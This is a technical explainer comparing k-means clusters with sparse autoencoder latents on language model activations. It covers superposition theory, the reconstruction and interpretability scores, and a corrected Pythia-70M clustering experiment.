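# K-means clusters compared with sparse autoencoder latents on language model activations

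## What is compared: activations, clusters, latents and the three scores

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on a language model's internal activity to try to break that activity into parts a person can understand. K-means, a much older and simpler method, sorts vectors (long lists of numbers) into groups and represents each vector by the average of its group. Both methods replace a vector with entries from a fixed dictionary, and they differ mainly in how many entries they can use at once. An SAE usually uses between twenty and two hundred entries per vector, each with its own strength, while K-means uses only one.

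Nobody has a list of the true parts of a language model's activity, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect scores, such as how closely the SAE reconstructs its input vector. K-means can get the same scores. If k-means, which assigns each activation to a single cluster, scores as well as an SAE, then the SAE's scores presumably don't show that the activity is a sum of many separate features, because k-means never adds anything up. They may show only that the vectors bunch together, or that a dictionary with thousands of entries can approximate most activations passably.

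### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer, each token has a vector called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. An activation is the value of the vector for one token at one layer. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google often used in this literature, an activation is a list of 2,304 numbers.

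Single units in a network are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One suspected cause is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is roughly a property of the input, such as "this text is in Korean", that has its own direction in the network's activation space.

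*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) produced the effect in a small network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When all five features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The directions in a pentagon overlap, so one active feature looks like a faint activation of its neighbours. This interference is tolerable if few features are active together, because a nonlinear step can filter out small values. An n-dimensional space has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n, so larger spaces can hold far more features this way.

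If real language models work this way, an activation is the sum of a few feature directions, each multiplied by a strength, and the task is to recover these terms from their sum, which is hard. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, a single linear map that recovers every combination of features needs a layer whose width is nearly quadratic in the number of features. When features are sparse, a nonlinear decoder can suppress the interference between them, though it shrinks the values it recovers.

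Superposition remains a hypothesis about large models, and Elhage and colleagues were unsure how far their toy networks generalise. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) offer a rival view in *From Directions to Regions*. They argue that methods built on global directions overlook concepts with a nonlinear or multidimensional structure, and they model activations as falling into regions, each with a centre and a few directions of local variation. K-means is the simplest form of this model, with only the centres.

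### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths z, and the decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation x̂:

z = ReLU(Ex + e)

x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are matrices of learned weights, e and b are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The list z has one entry for each latent. The number of latents is the dictionary size K, normally several times the length of x. Each column of D is the decoder direction of one latent, so the second formula is a constant plus a weighted sum of directions, the form that superposition predicts. L0 is the number of nonzero entries in z, and so the number of latents the SAE uses to describe one activation.

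Nothing in the two formulas keeps L0 small. In the basic design the training objective does it, by minimising

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the strengths, weighted by the constant λ. Designers also hold the columns of D at a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the columns very long. The penalty is imperfect because it depends on the size of a strength as well as its presence, and so pulls every strength towards zero. It also controls L0 only indirectly, so the researcher has to tune λ until L0 is about right.

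Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided both problems with a different encoder:

z = TopK(E(x − b))

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so L0 is always k and training minimizes only the reconstruction error. On GPT-2 small, this design reconstructed activations more accurately than the ReLU design at the same L0. K-means is the limiting case of this design, with one active entry whose strength is always 1.

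### K-means

K-means takes a set of activations and a number of clusters K, which is its dictionary size. It then runs as follows.

1. Choose K starting points as the first centroids, for instance K activations picked at random.
2. Assign every activation to the nearest centroid.
3. Move each centroid to the mean of the activations assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no activation changes cluster.

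Suppose we run K-means with K = 2 on the six points (0,0), (0,3), (3,0), (6,6), (6,9) and (9,6), starting from a poor choice of centroids, (0,0) and (3,0). In the first round, (0,0) and (0,3) go to the first centroid and the other four points go to the second. The means of these groups, (0, 1.5) and (6, 5.25), become the new centroids. In the second round, (3,0) is closer to the first centroid, so it moves to the first group, and the means become (1,1) and (7,7). A third round changes nothing, so the procedure stops.

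Neither step can increase the total squared distance between the points and their centroids, so the procedure always converges. It may converge to only a local optimum, and a different initialization can give different clusters.

K-means reconstructs a new activation as its nearest centroid. This is a one-hot code, in which one dictionary element has the value 1 and all the others have the value 0. In the example, (0,3) and (3,0) both become (1,1), so the difference between them is lost. An SAE could record that difference by activating a second latent or by activating the same latent at a different strength.

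### The three scores

Variance explained measures how much better the reconstruction is than a constant guess. With x̄ for the mean of all activations, the formula is

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

A method that always returned the mean would score 0, and a perfect copy would score 1. The squared distances from the six points to their overall mean, (4,4), sum to 132, and those to their cluster centroids sum to 24, so two clusters explain 1 − 24/132, or 82%, of the variance. Different readings of this formula have already distorted one k-means comparison.

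Variance explained counts every direction of error equally, whether or not the language model uses it, and it doesn't show whether the dictionary is the right one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested the second point on artificial data with known answers. The data were 100-dimensional vectors built from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four types of SAE, trained with matching dictionary size and L0, all explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them the most frequent, while the TopK design recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore explain much of the variance with a mostly wrong dictionary, even where the data really are sparse sums.

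Loss recovered brings the language model back in. The experimenter runs the model on some text, replaces the activation at one layer with its reconstruction, and lets the remaining layers finish. The model's loss measures how badly it then predicts the next token. Write H for the loss with the original activations, Hᵣ for the loss with the reconstructions, and H₀ for the loss when zeros replace the activations:

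loss recovered = (H₀ − Hᵣ) / (H₀ − H)

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight evaluations for SAEs, uses this definition. Its weakness is that zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. With invented losses of 3 for the intact model, 12 for the zeroed one and 3.9 for the reconstruction, the score is 90%. If the baseline used the mean activation instead of zeros and its loss were only 7, the same reconstruction would score 78%. The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained, with 16 million latents, recovered 98.2% of the loss in GPT-4, yet the model with the reconstruction in place predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's training compute. A small difference in score, such as 97% against 99%, can therefore mean a large difference in how well the model predicts text.

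The automated interpretability score applies to individual dictionary elements. SAEBench first records where each latent is active across 2 million tokens of text and samples 1,000 latents that are active at least sometimes. It then uses a language model, GPT-4o mini, in two phases. In the first phase, GPT-4o mini receives passages in which a latent is active, with the relevant tokens marked, and writes a short description of what they have in common. Some of these passages have the strongest activations, and the rest are drawn at random with a weighting towards stronger ones. In the second phase, it receives the description and fourteen new, unmarked passages in shuffled order. Ten are random, two are among the strongest for that latent, and two come from the weighted draw. GPT-4o mini predicts which passages activate the latent, and the score is the share of correct predictions.

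For k-means, "active" has to mean "assigned to this cluster". A cluster has no activation strength, so experimenters usually rank examples by their closeness to the centroid instead.

A high score here can be easy to get. If none of the ten random passages activates the latent, a judge that always answered "inactive" would score 71%. Korznikov and colleagues used a hundred passages per latent, half of them activating, where the same judge would score 50%, so scores from the two set-ups are not comparable. Broad descriptions also tend to score well. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the description "stop" scored highly under an earlier scoring method. Ten random passages would seldom expose that mistake, since few of them would contain the word. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, from the research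 group EleutherAI, points out that a low score can result from either an obscure latent or a bad description.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained an SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, keeping its decoder directions close to their random starting values. At an L0 of 160, its latents averaged 0.88 on this score, against 0.90 for the same design without the restriction. If near-random directions do that well, a good score is weak evidence that either k-means clusters or SAE latents are the model's own units.

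### Conditions of a fair comparison

Dictionary size matters most for reconstruction. Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both observe that an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly and reveal nothing, because it would hold an entry for each possible vector. K-means with enough clusters does the same. A larger K makes a low error easier to reach, so we learn little about the methods by comparing them at different sizes. Even with the same K, the sizes are only roughly equal, because an SAE learns an encoder vector and a decoder vector for each latent, while k-means learns one vector per cluster. But some latents may never activate. Gao and colleagues found that, without countermeasures, up to 90% of an SAE's latents could be dead in this way.

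The L0 of k-means cannot match that of the SAEs because it is fixed at 1. Karvonen and colleagues advise anyone testing a new kind of SAE to train several with L0 between 20 and 200, since many scores change with L0. The sensible equivalent for k-means is to compare its single result with those of SAEs across a range of L0 values, preferably including very small ones.

The gap in L0 also affects interpretability scores, because each token belongs to exactly one cluster but activates many latents. Over 2 million tokens, a clustering with K = 16,384 has an average of about 122 tokens per cluster. In an SAE of the same size with an L0 of 80, the average latent is active on nearly 9,800 tokens, so an interpretation of it has to fit a much larger and probably more varied set of examples.

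Unequal dictionary sizes can reverse this. The 2026 forum post *unsupervised feature discovery via simple clustering* compares sets of 64 to 2,048 clusters with an SAE of 65,536 latents, on layer 20 of the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A language model judged the top twenty examples of each cluster or latent. With 64 clusters, each cluster had about 161,000 candidate examples on average, so the top twenty were the nearest 0.01%. The average latent had 39 candidates, so its top twenty were about half of them and included weak activations. The post gives this as a likely reason the SAE scored lower.

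The amount of training data also usually differs. The SAEs in SAEBench were trained on 500 million tokens. The forum post fitted its centroids on 1 million activations, and Shafran and colleagues used 4 million for the k-means step that initializes their own, richer model. With 32,000 clusters, 4 million activations average about 125 per centroid. Centroids fitted to so few examples match those examples better than they match new text, so both methods should be scored on text that neither was trained on. The shortfall may matter less than it looks, at least for SAEs, since many of the SAEBench scores were already close to their final level after 50 million tokens.

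Both methods also need activations from the same layer, scaled in the same way. The residual stream vector grows steeply longer with depth, as the forum post *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports for GPT-2 XL. Karvonen and colleagues divide all activations by one constant, which leaves variance explained unchanged. Gao and colleagues rescale each activation to length 1, which removes differences in length. This probably favours k-means, which would otherwise need two centroids to represent the same direction at two lengths, while an SAE can do so by changing the strength of one latent.

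The evaluation text must also be the same, including how special tokens are treated. No tokens precede the beginning-of-text marker, so its activation is always the same vector, and a single centroid can reproduce it exactly. If that vector lies far from the rest, it increases the total variance without adding error. In the six-point example, adding a seventh point at (100,100) with its own centroid raises variance explained from 82% to 99.8%, although the original six points are described no better than before. SAEBench excludes these markers from all its evaluations.

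## What theory predicts for one cluster against many latents

Because k-means is a limiting case of the TopK SAE, an ideal SAE with the same dictionary size reconstructs activations at least as well as k-means. The gap should be large if each activation is a sum of many features, which a single centroid approximates poorly, and small if the activations form tight groups.

### K-means as a top-1 autoencoder

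Dictionary learning means finding a matrix D of dictionary elements, and a code z for each activation x, such that Dz is close to x. With the K centroids as the columns of D, k-means minimises

Σ ‖x − Dz‖², where each z is a one-hot code

*k-Means Clustering Is Matrix Factorization* (2015) shows algebraically that k-means can be written as a matrix factorisation. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) lists k-means and SAEs as the same factorisation with different constraints on the code.

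The two methods seem to choose their elements differently, since k-means compares distances and an SAE encoder takes dot products. But the squared distance expands to

‖x − c‖² = ‖x‖² − 2c·x + ‖c‖²

and ‖x‖² is the same for every centroid. The nearest centroid is therefore the one with the largest value of

c·x − ½‖c‖²

The k-means score for each centroid is a dot product plus a constant, the same form an SAE encoder computes before its nonlinear step. To load a clustering into SAE code, an experimenter can use the centroids as both the encoder rows and the decoder columns, set each latent's encoder offset to minus half the squared length of its centroid, and set the decoder offset to zero. The nonlinear step then replaces the largest score with 1 and all others with 0.

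In the six-point example, the centroids were (1,1) and (7,7). The point (3,0) has dot products of 3 and 21 with them, so without the offsets it would be assigned to (7,7), the wrong centroid. With the offsets, the scores are 2 and −28, and it is correctly assigned to (1,1). For the point (0,0), the scores with offsets are −1 and −49. An ordinary ReLU would set both to zero, so the code would not indicate any cluster.

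A normal top-1 SAE lets the strength vary instead of fixing it at 1. For a given centroid c, the best strength is a = c·x / ‖c‖² (or zero, if that is negative), and using it instead of 1 lowers the squared error by (a − 1)²‖c‖². This reduction is never negative, so an optimal top-1 code with free strengths reconstructs at least as well as k-means, even with the k-means centroids as its dictionary. In the six-point example, free strengths cut the total error from 24 to 18 and raise variance explained from 82% to 86%. They also make one of the two elements redundant, because (1,1) and (7,7) lie on the same line from the origin and a single latent along that line gives the same reconstructions as both.

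These predictions apply to optimal codes. A trained SAE may have dead latents, or its encoder may pick the wrong latent. If a TopK SAE reconstructs worse than k-means of the same size, its training is probably the cause.

*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) uses both kinds of top-1 code. Exemplar Partitioning (EP) is a one-pass relative of k-means that centres all activations, scales them to length 1, and assigns each one to the nearest stored example. The paper's classification tests use only the index of the region, but its reconstruction tests also keep a strength. Rumbelow warns against treating the two as the same compression scheme, and the same caution applies to any k-means score obtained with free strengths.

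### Three attributes, thirty latents or a thousand clusters

Suppose that every activation encodes three independent attributes: a colour, a language and a grammatical role. Each has ten equally likely values, and each of the thirty values has its own direction of length 1, perpendicular to all the others. The model adds the three relevant directions with weights 3, 2 and 1, so a red English noun has the activation

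3·red + 2·English + 1·noun

An SAE with thirty latents and an L0 of 3 describes all 1,000 combinations exactly.

To capture more than one attribute, k-means needs a separate cluster for each combination of values. An attribute with weight w contributes 0.9w² to the variance, which gives 8.1 for colour, 3.6 for language and 0.9 for role, or 12.6 in total. Ten clusters, one for each colour, explain 8.1/12.6, or 64%, of the variance. A hundred clusters, one for each pair of colour and language, explain 93%, and 1,000 explain all of it. No other set of 10 or 100 centroids would do better on this data. With thirty clusters, the size of the SAE's dictionary, splitting each colour cluster into three groups of languages explains about 71%.

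Despite those respectable percentages, the clusters correspond poorly to individual attributes. With ten clusters, each matches one colour, but with a hundred, even "red" is spread over ten of them. No cluster represents a language alone or a role alone, whatever the number of clusters. A fourth ten-valued attribute would add ten latents to the SAE but multiply the number of clusters needed for a perfect score by ten.

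Rumbelow makes the same argument about EP and tested it on a small scale with real activations from the last token at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The inputs were 300 strings of a number followed by two different colours, such as "40 (blue) red". With a loose distance threshold, EP produced three regions, one for each final colour. With a tighter threshold, it produced seven, which matched the six ordered colour pairs almost exactly (adjusted Rand index 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement). In a version where yellow never came last, yellow got no region of its own, but it did split the red and blue regions once the threshold was tight enough.

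The distances to all the centroids still carried information about the weaker attribute that the index of the nearest centroid discarded. With three regions, the second-nearest region was always the bracketed colour. Subtracting one centroid from another can also recover attributes. In the example above, the centroid for red English nouns minus the one for red French nouns leaves only the difference between English and French. But k-means doesn't identify which pairs to subtract.

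Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, prove a general version for data in which each activation is the sum of two factors that occupy perpendicular subspaces. If a dictionary of points covers these sums to within a distance ε, and the second factor always has a length of at least δ, then every dictionary point lies at least δ − ε from the set of pure values of the first factor. With 1,000 clusters in the attribute example, ε is zero and the second factor, language and role together, has length √5, so no centroid comes within 2.2 of pure red. The result also covers methods that blend several points with weights that sum to 1, because mixing two points mixes all their attributes at once.

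### How much a cluster index can carry

Part of the SAE's advantage comes from using more bits to describe each activation, rather than from features. Identifying one of 16,384 clusters takes 14 bits, since 2¹⁴ = 16,384. There are about 2³³⁰ ways to choose 32 latents from a dictionary of the same size, so identifying the active latents takes about 330 bits, not counting their strengths. K-means would need around 10⁹⁹ centroids to have that many possible outputs.

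These are upper limits, because some latents are much more common than others and many combinations never occur. Still, a description that can be more than twenty times as long ought to reconstruct better, whatever structure the activations have. In the attribute example, the SAE's advantage is a smaller dictionary, with thirty latents instead of 1,000 clusters. Its description of each activation is slightly longer, since naming three of the thirty latents takes 12 bits and naming one of the 1,000 clusters takes 10.

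Rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with lossy compression, turns bits into a limit on variance explained. The simplest case is isotropic Gaussian noise, which has the same variance in every direction and no other structure. If it has n dimensions, a description of R bits leaves at least this share of the variance unexplained:

2^(−2R/n)

For random data spread evenly across 512 dimensions, the width of the small open model Pythia-70M, 16,384 centroids (14 bits) can explain at most about 3.7% of the variance. Even 330 bits could explain no more than 59%. These limits apply to fresh samples. Centroids fitted to six examples each would appear to explain about a sixth of the variance in pure noise, because the mean of six points absorbs that much of their scatter. A high k-means score on supposedly random data would therefore suggest an uneven spread, overfitting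 or a bug.

So if k-means explains most of the variance of real activations, they are far from isotropic noise. This is a weak conclusion, since nobody expected them to be isotropic. Activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and that alone can produce a high score. For example, if four directions hold 80% of the variance in equal parts and the other 508 share the rest, using all 14 bits on those four leaves less than 1% of their variance unexplained. A clustering could then explain up to 79% of the total, even if the data contain neither clusters nor features.

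A better baseline is a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the activations. The experimenter draws random vectors from it, runs k-means with the same K, and scores the result in the same way. This baseline is much harder to beat than isotropic noise. It keeps the uneven spread of the activations and removes everything else, so any higher score on the real activations must come from other structure. For a given covariance, the Gaussian is also the hardest distribution to compress, so an ideal code should never do worse on the real activations than on the Gaussian.

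The attribute data show how to read such a gap:

| Clusters | Variance explained in the attribute data | Most that any code of this size could explain in a Gaussian with the same covariance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 26% |
| 100 | 93% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 53% |

K-means easily exceeds the Gaussian limit, but these data are sums of features by construction, so a better result than on a matched Gaussian is evidence of structure but not of clusters. SAE results need to be compared with the same baseline for the same reason.

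### Sums of features or regions

The attribute example relied on the disputed assumption that activations are sums. The usual version of this view, called the linear representation hypothesis, is that each concept has one direction. Bhalla and colleagues think this is too narrow. At layer 19 of the open model Llama-3.1-8B, they found that activations for days of the week form a circle and those for colours form a curved surface. When they moved an activation gradually from one day or colour to the next, the model's output probabilities also changed smoothly.

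Bhalla and colleagues still model an activation as a sum of a few points, each taken from a different curved surface, or manifold. In the simplest case, each manifold is a straight ray, and the model reduces to the linear hypothesis. Since one activation can combine points from several manifolds, no single cluster label for it could be right. The researchers therefore look for groups among the SAE's latents instead of among the activations. They say they are not claiming that networks satisfy this model.

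Shafran and colleagues start from evidence that activations cover the space unevenly, cluster by meaning, and vary within a cluster in only a few ways. Their objection to global directions is that a concept with several dimensions ends up scattered over many of them, with nothing built into the dictionary to show which ones belong together. Their regional model, a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), approximates an activation as

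x ≈ μ + Wz

Here μ is the region's centre, W holds the local directions of displacement from it (ten in their models), and z gives the position along those directions. Because μ is a location, their method pushes a model towards a concept by moving the activation part of the way to μ, whereas a user of SAEs would add a direction.

The two views differ most clearly over whether a direction means the same thing everywhere. If the model adds features, an MFA with one region for each of ten colours could treat language as variation within each region, but it would wastefully learn the same language directions ten times. If English and French instead differed in one direction for colour words and in another for verbs, a global dictionary would need separate latents for the two cases, and regions would be the more compact description.

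A good test would fit both methods to half of the 1,000 attribute combinations, with every attribute value represented, and score them on the other half. Thirty correct latents would reconstruct the held-out combinations exactly, while k-means could only return a centroid fitted to the first half. Scores on ordinary text are a weak test of this, because the common combinations probably occur in both the training and evaluation text.

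Rumbelow takes a position between the two, accepting that an activation may be a weighted sum of features but claiming that many purposes, such as detecting a concept or seeing what fine-tuning changed, don't require recovering the terms of the sum.

### The geometry that each encoder assumes

The choice of SAE bears on this dispute because each design makes assumptions about how concepts are arranged. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) calls the set of activations on which a latent is active its receptive field. A latent can match a concept only if its receptive field can take the concept's shape. In ReLU SAEs, and in JumpReLU SAEs, which add a minimum threshold for each latent's strength, the receptive field is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. These designs assume that a flat boundary can separate each concept from all the others.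 In a TopK SAE, only the k strongest latents stay active, so each receptive field is a bundle of pyramids spreading from a point. This design assumes that concepts differ in angle and that they all need the same number of latents.

A k-means cluster is active on the cell of points closer to its centroid than to any other. The cell can be small and closed on all sides, so k-means can separate two groups that lie in the same direction at different distances, which half-spaces often cannot do. Hindupur and colleagues built an SAE with a similar property, called SpaDE, which computes the distance from the activation to each learned prototype and activates a few of the nearest. With a large enough scaling constant, only the nearest prototype stays active, and the encoder follows the k-means assignment rule.

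The experiments compared the designs on artificial two-dimensional clusters. A flat boundary could isolate the clusters far from the origin but not those close to it. Latents were scored by F1, which is 1 when a latent is active on all of a concept's points and no others. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached 1 on an outer cluster but never passed 0.5 on an inner one, while SpaDE's best latents reached 1 on both. In a small transformer trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, SpaDE's best latents also matched the parts of speech perfectly.

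These tests suit prototypes because the concepts in them are mutually exclusive, since a point belongs to one cluster and a word has one part of speech. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge this restriction. The tests leave out concepts that occur together, which is the case where the attribute example predicts trouble for k-means.

Another of their experiments used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, which varied evenly in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. TopK SAEs explained 80% of the variance within a cluster only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. By the Gaussian bound, even if k-means placed all 16,384 centroids in one cluster, they could explain at most 96% of its internal variance in 6 dimensions and 14% in 126. One-hot codes can therefore capture most of the variation within a cluster only when that variation has very few dimensions.

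### When a one-hot code is optimal

An SAE can also end up with cluster-like codes of its own accord. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives conditions that any optimal code must meet under the L1 penalty, and applies them to mutually exclusive categories. Let category k occur with probability q_k, and let no category be active with probability q₀. Give each category its own latent, and write θ_kj for the angle between the decoder directions of categories k and j. If q₀ is above zero, this one-hot code passes the test exactly when, for every category k,

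Σ q_j (1 − cos θ_kj) ≤ 1, summing over all the other categories j

For perpendicular directions, the sum is 1 − q₀ − q_k, which is always below 1, so the code is stable. Directions that point away from each other make the sum larger. If q₀ plus the probability of the rarest category is at least one half, the code is stable whatever the angles are.

In k-means, q₀ is zero because every activation belongs to a cluster. Dorrell shows that a one-hot code then can't minimize an L1-trained SAE's loss if the code's directions are perpendicular or closer together. Moving a small part of every direction into the decoder offset reduces all the latent strengths, and so the penalty, in proportion to the size of the move, while the reconstruction error grows only with its square, so a small enough move lowers the loss. The code can still be optimal if the directions point away from one another, as they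 do for three equally likely categories at 120 degrees around their mean. An L1-trained SAE can therefore represent an always-present variable with a one-hot code, but its decoder directions won't be the raw centroids.

The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and they describe ideal codes that aren't limited by an encoder. Real SAEs still seem to satisfy them. Dorrell tested about 3,700 latents of an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and found no violations among 14 million pairs. Violations appeared when the same SAE processed French, German or computer code.

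Hierarchies push SAEs further towards exclusive categories. A "labrador" latent that is active only when a "dog" latent is active fails Dorrell's test unless the two latents' directions coincide. The code becomes stable if "dog" stops responding to labradors or splits into separate breeds, both of which replace the overlapping concepts with mutually exclusive ones.

In a wide enough dictionary, the L1 penalty favours one active latent per activation, even when the data are sums. Describing a red English noun with three latents gives a penalty of 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, while a single latent pointing in the direction of that activation gives a penalty of only √14, or about 3.7. With 1,000 latents, an ideal L1-penalised SAE would therefore give each combination its own latent, which is the same partition that k-means finds with 1,000 clusters. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, so with an L0 of 3 and a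 dictionary that large, it could reconstruct these data perfectly using either thirty attribute latents or 1,000 combination latents. Reconstruction error could not show which it had learned.

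## Reconstruction error: the experiments from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-8B

Stefan Heimersheim, a research scientist at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, once considered the reconstruction scores of SAEs fairly solid evidence for superposition, because an SAE can compress an activation of 512 numbers into about 100 latents with little loss. In early 2025 he published a weekend experiment that tested this reasoning. He argued that if activations bunch together and SAEs exploit the bunching, a sensible clustering method should reconstruct them about as well.

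### K-means on Pythia-70M

Heimersheim used Pythia-70M, which has six layers. He took residual stream activations after layers 3 and 4 (counting from zero) and ran k-means with 4,096 and 16,384 clusters, the same dictionary sizes as the SAEs that SAEBench provides for those layers. The text came from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, in passages of 128 tokens. He fitted each clustering to either 100,000 or 1 million activations. His published code scores the clusterings on a further 100,000 activations. It shuffles all the activations before splitting them, so the two sets may include activations from the same documents, though no activation is in both.

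With 1 million training activations, k-means explained 72–87% of the variance:

| Layer | Clusters | Variance explained | Same result, without subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,096 | 85.7% | 88.9% |
| 3 | 16,384 | 87.4% | 90.2% |
| 4 | 4,096 | 72.0% | 80.4% |
| 4 | 16,384 | 75.1% | 82.6% |

Basic ReLU SAEs scored about the same as k-means, while the better SAEs often scored over 90%. When Heimersheim plotted the scores against L0 on a logarithmic scale, k-means and the SAEs fell roughly on a straight line, so k-means did about as well as one would expect from an SAE with an L0 of 1. He concluded that the result was evidence neither for nor against SAEs. He also suspected that these SAEs were weak because they had only 8 or 32 latents per activation dimension, but he had limited k-means to the same dictionary sizes.

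He tried two variants. The first turns the clustering into a top-1 SAE in which the strength of the chosen latent can vary. It subtracts the mean activation, scales every centroid to length 1, picks the centroid with the largest dot product, and uses that dot product as the strength. This variant had slightly lower reconstruction error than plain k-means, as theory predicts.

The second variant gives k-means some help from principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Heimersheim recorded each activation's exact position along the first n of these directions, subtracted that part, and clustered what was left. The L0 is then n + 1. He kept the total dictionary size fixed by using n fewer clusters. With 16,384 entries in total, the scores were:

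| Principal components | L0 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain k-means) | 1 | 87.4% | 75.1% |
| 1 | 2 | 87.7% | 75.5% |
| 10 | 11 | 90.1% | 78.8% |
| 20 | 21 | 91.2% | 80.5% |
| 50 | 51 | 93.2% | 84.0% |
| 100 | 101 | 95.0% | 87.7% |
| 200 | 201 | 97.0% | 92.5% |

Heimersheim judged that this combination did roughly as well as the basic SAEs. It is in some ways a fairer comparison with SAEs than plain k-means, because it can use as many numbers per activation as an SAE. But its principal components are the same for every token, so it has none of the selectivity that makes an SAE latent worth interpreting. If it still matches an SAE on variance explained, that score doesn't measure selectivity.

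### Two mistakes in the first version

The first version of the post made a much stronger claim, that clustering explained up to 90% of the variance and that only SAEs with an L0 above 100 could match it. Josh Engels, another interpretability researcher, and Adam Karvonen of SAEBench pointed out errors, and Heimersheim corrected the post. Both errors were in the formula for variance explained.

The smaller mistake was in the denominator. Heimersheim had forgotten to subtract the mean, so he divided the reconstruction error by the average squared length of the activations instead of by their variance. This can greatly inflate the score. Suppose the mean activation has a squared length of 9, the variance around it is 1, and the reconstruction error is 0.3. The correct score is 1 − 0.3/1, or 70%. Without subtracting the mean, the denominator becomes 9 + 1 = 10 and the score is 97%. A method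 that always returned the mean would score 90% instead of 0%.

In Pythia-70M the effect was milder, 3 to 8 percentage points. From the two columns of the first table, the squared length of the mean works out to only about 0.29 times the variance at layer 3 and 0.43 times at layer 4, compared with 9 times in the example. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), which presents a set of 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, also defines explained variance without subtracting the mean, so its percentages are not comparable with k-means scores computed in the usual way.

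Heimersheim said the other problem mattered more. He had scored k-means with one definition of variance explained and taken the SAE scores from SAEBench, whose code used another. His definition, the usual one, divides the average error by the average squared distance from the mean. The SAEBench code computes the ratio of error to squared distance for each activation, then averages the ratios.

The two definitions agree if the method reconstructs every activation equally well relative to its distance from the mean, but they can disagree when a few activations lie very far from it. Suppose 99 activations have a squared distance of 1 from the mean, one has a squared distance of 201, and each has a reconstruction error of 0.3. The total error is 30 and the total squared distance is 300, so by the first definition the method explains 90% of the variance. By the second, 30% is unexplained for each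 of the 99 ordinary activations and almost nothing for the outlier, so the method explains about 70%. In this example, scoring k-means the first way and an SAE the second way would produce a 20-point gap even if their errors were identical.

Heimersheim found that the two definitions gave approximately proportional results across SAEs at a given layer, with a different ratio at each layer. SAEs at the same layer can therefore be compared using either definition, as long as the same one is used for all of them. His earlier comparison had mixed the two definitions and produced what he called "nonsense results". When he scored everything by the first definition, the better SAEs clearly outperformed k-means.

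The original graph had contained a sign of the bookkeeping error, because it showed TopK SAEs with 20 active latents doing worse than k-means, which uses one. Engels wrote that SAEs with a low k should do at least as well as k-means and that he would be a little suspicious of any result to the contrary. Heimersheim agreed that an optimal top-1 SAE should find the k-means solution, and said he was confused about why the larger ones did so badly. It therefore seems sensible to check for bookkeeping errors first whenever k-means appears to win.

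### How much of the score comes from one direction

Even the corrected percentages are hard to interpret, because a single direction may account for most of them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) examined the middle layers of ten language models and found that in all of them the first principal component accounted for at least 70% of the variance. The cause is massive activations, which are enormous values that a few dimensions take at a few token positions, often the first. These values depend little on what the text is about.

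A method that reproduces this one direction gets most of the available score and may still do badly on everything else. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first principal component unexplained. If w is the share of variance along that component, and the method reproduces it almost perfectly, then

unexplained share outside the component ≈ unexplained share overall / (1 − w)

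Delisle and Tan did not test k-means, but one of their ten models was Pythia-70M at layer 3, the same model and layer that Heimersheim clustered first. The first principal component was less dominant only in the two Gemma models, where the higher figure was 78%, so the figure for Pythia-70M must have been above 78%. Heimersheim's PCA results suggest that k-means reproduces this component very well. Giving k-means the exact position along the first principal component raised its score at layer 3 from 87.4% to only 87.7%, so its error in that direction can hardly have been more than 0.3% of the total variance.

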